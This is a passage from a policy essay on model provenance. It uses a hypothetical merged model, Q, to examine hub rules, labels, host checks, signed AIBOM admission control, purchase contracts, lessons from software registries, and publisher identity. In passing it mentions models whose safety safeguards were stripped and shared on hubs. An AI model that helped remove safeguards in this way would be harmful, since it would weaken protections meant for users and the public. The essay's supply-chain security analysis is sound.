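Hugging Face has no such requirement. It describes the base model, licence and training datasets as fields that an uploader can fill in. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) require a new user to give an "accurate and valid" email address, username and full name, but don't mention any check. Uploaders must have the right to post their content, and the content must not be misleading. Q would break the rule against misleading content if the modifier had called it an original model, but a blank field may not count as misleading.

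One clause in the terms comes closer to requiring records to be kept. If content carries notice of a customary licence, neither Hugging Face nor the user may remove the reference to it. The modifier may have broken this rule if F's folder contained a licence notice and Q's doesn't. But the company couldn't complain until it discovered that Q came from F.

The hub's content policy covers a model's purpose, not its origin. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ConductAtlas' change-tracking page, dates the policy to 10 April 2025 and had recorded no change by 21 October 2026. Uploaders must try to minimise the risk that others will use their content to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas also quotes a restriction on content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model with its safeguards removed was not necessarily designed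 for that purpose. Hugging Face did not tell him why it took down one model advertised for cyberattacks and left others up. Q's page states no purpose, so the policy gives the hub little reason to look at it.

Hugging Face does check files for malicious code. The security company Protect AI scans models, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Hugging Face could also show how a model's weights compare with those of well-known base models alongside these results. The comparison would probably link Q to B, though not to F, and Hugging Face could then ask the modifier why the base_model field was blank.

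Refusing Q would keep it off only one hub. Pressure from payment processors led Civitai, a hub popular for image generators, to announce a ban in May 2025 on models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. Q's modifier could move to another hub just as easily, or send people the files directly. Removing Q later would not affect copies already downloaded.

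### Labels, search and ranking

A hub could also accept Q and show that its record is missing. Users can already filter models by the base_model field, so somebody browsing B's derivatives won't see Q. This is a mild penalty, and the modifier may even welcome it, since the laboratory's staff could be browsing the same list.

A label such as "no base model declared" would warn people without accusing anyone. But about 70% of models would carry it today, so users would soon stop noticing it. It would work better if the hub asked for the missing facts only once a model became popular, say after 1,000 downloads. The hub would then never need to contact most hobbyists and could focus on the models that could do the most damage.

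Ranking is more powerful than labelling but easier to manipulate. Hugging Face says that visits and likes move a model up its Trending list. The fake OpenAI repository reached the top with 667 likes, though CSO Online (2026) reports that this number was almost certainly inflated. Ranking models by how complete their records are would not have stopped the fake repository, because its model card was a copy of OpenAI's. The hub would have to reward records that it could tie to a known signer.

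Changes to search would also miss many users. Hugging Face tells publishers that most people discover models through social media, chat channels and newsletters. Someone who follows a link to Q will see a label on its page but not its place in the rankings. Neither would affect a program that downloads Q by name.

### Companies that run models for others

Many developers never download a model's weights. They pay a host such as Fireworks, which Clubic describes as running and training open models for its customers. The host has the files, so it could verify signatures and compare weights before offering a model, and its decision would affect all its customers.

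Google's Vertex AI already refuses Hugging Face models whose authors have disappeared. A host could apply a similar rule to models without a known parent. Q would then be missing from the host's catalogue, and a developer who uploaded Q as a private model would have to answer a question about its origin.

Hosts have a reason not to ask for a missing record, because they earn money when customers run models. Attackers also target them. Clubic reports that intruders at Fireworks viewed some customers' datasets and unfinished weights, and that the security company Wiz counted at least nine AI development platforms that reported break-ins in October 2026. A host's assurance that a model is authentic is therefore weaker than the publisher's signature.

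In any case, Q is quantized, so many people can run it at home without a host.

### A check before deployment

A firm can set its own rules for what runs on its servers. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, demonstrates this on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers managed by software that decides which programs may start. The cluster has no internet connection. Before a model can load, the cluster checks four things:

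1. The model comes from the firm's internal registry, and the request identifies it by hash.
2. The model has a valid signature from the firm's own key.
3. It has an AIBOM, signed with the same key.
4. The AIBOM declares a licence that the firm allows, which here means Apache-2.0 or MIT.

In the main demonstration, the cluster refused a correctly signed model because its AIBOM declared version 3 of the GPL, which the site did not allow. A signature check alone would have let the model through. Mikhalev runs the test every day with one model that should pass and six that should fail, including an unsigned model, one signed by a stranger and one without an AIBOM. He confirms that each fails for the right reason, because a model rejected for the wrong reason could hide a broken rule.

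This is one engineer's demonstration, so it doesn't show how many firms do anything similar. But it uses only free software and a few lines of policy, so cost is a weak reason for a firm that already runs such a cluster not to do the same.

Adding a rule about base models would be simple too. The firm could refuse any model whose AIBOM has no ancestor, with an exception for models trained from scratch. SPDX makes the exception easy to write, because it has separate values for "none" and "no information". With that rule added, the check would treat F and several versions of Q like this:

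| Model presented to the cluster | Result |
|---|---|
| F, with an AIBOM that names B | Admitted |
| Q, as downloaded | Refused, no trusted signature |
| Q, signed by its modifier | Refused, not the firm's key |
| Q, signed by the firm, with its base given as unknown | Refused, no known base model |
| Q, signed by the firm, with an AIBOM that names the wrong parent | Admitted |

The last two rows depend on the firm's own staff. In Mikhalev's design, the firm signs both the model and the AIBOM, so someone there has to decide what to write. The rule is mainly useful because it makes that person find out where Q came from before anyone can run it on the cluster. If they copy a false parent from the model's page, the cluster will accept it. Employees can also avoid the check by running Q on a laptop or using an online service that hosts it.

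### Terms in a purchase contract

A buyer can put similar demands into its contract with a supplier, even though it can't install a check on the supplier's servers. An article by lawyers on Mondaq describes a manufacturer whose inspection tool starts missing defects after the supplier updates the model. The cause could be corrupted training data, a tampered file or ordinary deterioration, and without records the manufacturer may not be able to tell which.

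The article suggests contract terms under which the supplier must

- provide an AIBOM with agreed minimum contents, and an account of the model's origin, training and testing;
- update both when it retrains the model or changes its data or components, and give notice before important changes reach production;
- promise that the records are materially accurate and complete, and cooperate with an audit if an error in them contributes to a failure;
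- obtain matching promises from its own suppliers.

If a supplier can't disclose something, the buyer could accept an outside security review or have a third party hold the information in escrow. These options would suit the company that made F, which knows what is in its support tickets but doesn't want to publish them. They wouldn't help the developer who built an application on Q, because that developer has no information to disclose.

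The developer can't meet the last term either, since Q's modifier has promised nothing and doesn't answer messages. The developer has to replace Q, admit that its origin is unknown and hope the buyer accepts that, or make a promise that may turn out to be false. Replacing Q with F would often be the sensible choice. The modifier then loses only a user who never paid, so nearly all the pressure falls on the developer.

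The lawyers also warn that a supplier's own assurance may not be enough in serious litigation or a forensic investigation. A cautious buyer would also ask for the upstream publishers' signatures. Smaller buyers often can't negotiate such terms, and people who download free software have no contract to put them in.

### What happened in software registries

Registries for ordinary software have already tried much of this. The two largest examples are npm, GitHub's registry for JavaScript packages, and PyPI, the registry for Python packages.

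Publishers used to upload releases with a long-lived token, a kind of password that a thief could reuse for years. The package registry PyPI introduced an alternative, trusted publishing, in April 2023, and npm followed in 2025. The publisher names an automated workflow, for example on GitHub, and the registry gives that workflow a token that expires within minutes. Both registries also display provenance attestations, which link a package to the source code and workflow that produced it.

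Neither registry made attestations compulsory. In its review of 2025, PyPI reported that more than 20% of that year's uploads used trusted publishing and 17% had an attestation. That is good progress for a feature introduced only in November 2024. Much of it probably happened because PyPI's standard tool for publishing from GitHub creates attestations by default.

Model hubs could copy this. Hugging Face says many libraries already add metadata to the model card on upload. If the program that merged F with the other model had written both names into Q's card, the modifier would have had to delete them to leave them out. This would prevent many careless omissions, though not deliberate concealment.

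Attacks on both registries have continued. In December 2024 attackers tampered with the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for computer vision, and put a cryptocurrency miner into two official releases. Those releases had valid attestations because the project's own workflow had published them. The attackers then used a stolen token to publish two more malicious releases, which had no attestations. An installer that required attestations would have rejected the second two, but pip, the usual Python installer, did not check for them.

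In September 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole npm developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of more than 500 packages. Clubic reports that GitHub has since tightened the conditions for publishing on npm, revoked old tokens and limited the life of new ones. These changes make stolen credentials less useful, but they don't help if an attacker controls the workflow itself, as happened at Ultralytics.

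Maven Central, the Java registry, requires signatures and still attracts publishers. But signatures are easy to require because software can produce and check them whatever the package contains. Checking whether Q's stated parents are its real ones is much harder.

### Should publishers have to prove who they are?

Security groups such as OpenSSF want software to verify signatures by default, which would make unsigned models stand out without requiring anyone's legal name.

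Others would restrict who can publish. Platforms could reserve uploads for verified members, or check developers' backgrounds before giving them access to certain features, as Clubic describes. This would make it much harder for a group to open hundreds of accounts to spread malware. Verification might also have hindered the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which began with a malicious dataset, although an attacker can steal a verified member's account.

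Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, fears that repeated attacks will force open platforms in this direction. In November 2026 she told a TechCrunch podcast that Hugging Face has to be permissive because it wants hobbyists with no institution behind them to be able to contribute. InternetUA's *Три атаки на платформи ШІ* (2026) reports her concern that open source could close just as it has won broad public support. Hugging Face has instead expanded its monitoring, tightened its network controls and begun replacing administrators' access tokens more often. Solaiman concedes that not every platform could afford this much monitoring.

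Her company benefits from having as many contributors as possible, but the burden she describes is real. A company can prove its identity once for hundreds of models, while a student with one model may give up. Zach Steindler, who works on supply-chain security at GitHub, argues that platforms can improve security without restricting contributors' access. The changes at npm support him so far, since they affect how publishers log in without changing who can publish.

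There are also good reasons to publish under a pseudonym. A researcher may want to show that a well-known model's safeguards are easy to remove without starting a dispute with an employer. Someone may publish a model that answers questions their government censors. A real name would add little to the technical value of this work. If Q's modifier had listed both parents, the value of α and the method of rounding, others could have repeated the merge and checked the result without knowing who the modifier was. A real name also doesn't guarantee a complete record, since Cursor used its own and left out its base model.

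A hub could therefore require a record of a model's lineage but not the name of whoever modified it. The company needs the lineage to find F's descendants and warn their users. The name matters mainly if somebody wants to punish the modifier.

A compulsory base_model field would collect plenty of careless answers, but a program can test them by comparing weights. If the modifier named an unrelated model as Q's parent, the comparison would probably find no connection. Sceptics expect compulsory records to become paperwork, and the experience with SBOMs during Log4Shell supports that expectation. Their objection is much stronger for fields that nobody can test, such as a description of private training data.

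### Between anonymity and a public name

A stable pseudonym would be one compromise. The hub would let anyone publish, but each account would register a signing key and sign every upload with it. The hub would give models signed with new keys less visibility at first, and more as the account's earlier models proved reliable.

Suppose Q's modifier had such a key, and the company found a fault in F. After a weight comparison linked Q to F, the hub could ask the key's holder to explain, put a warning on Q and rank everything else signed with that key lower. The modifier would have something to lose even while anonymous. A modifier who started again with a new key would face the newcomer's penalty that Friedman and Resnick describe, though one who never cared about visibility would lose nothing.

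Alternatively, the hub could verify the modifier's identity, keep it private and disclose it only under published conditions, such as a court order. Hugging Face already asks for a full name, so it would only need to check the name and set the conditions.

US copyright law already provides a limited version of this. If the company sends Hugging Face a takedown notice for Q, the hub will normally remove it. To get Q restored, the modifier has to give up their anonymity by sending a counter-notification, which by law must include their name, address and telephone number. The hub passes this on to the company, which, according to ConductAtlas, then has 14 business days to take legal action.

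But this procedure is for copyright complaints, not for faults or missing records. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, and if F has a permissive licence, the modifier may have been entitled to merge it. The example also shows why the conditions matter, since a company could use a complaint to unmask a critic if a complaint alone were enough to start the process.

Storing identities would also create a security risk, because a database that connects pseudonyms to passports would be an obvious target. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to NVIDIA, and intruders have already broken into it once. The hub could reduce the risk by having an outside service check the documents and confirm only that it knows who the person is. To identify a user, a court would then have to approach that service, possibly in another country, and a determined attacker could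 still use somebody else's passport.

### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion in September 2026. NVIDIA signs every model in its own catalogue, so it has the software and experience to bring signing to the largest hub. So far, the agreement has not visibly changed what Hugging Face asks of uploaders.

NVIDIA expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The article's sources say US Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

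In its announcement, NVIDIA promises to keep Hugging Face open to every model builder and doesn't mention signatures, provenance or verified publishers. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* reports a more formal commitment in a regulatory filing that users can keep uploading and downloading models of their choosing, "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices".

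That would make it awkward for NVIDIA to refuse models without records, though labels and optional signing would be consistent with the promise. Ranking signed models higher would be more delicate. NVIDIA says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. Its own models would be among the first to benefit from such a ranking, and competitors could reasonably ask who had chosen the rule.
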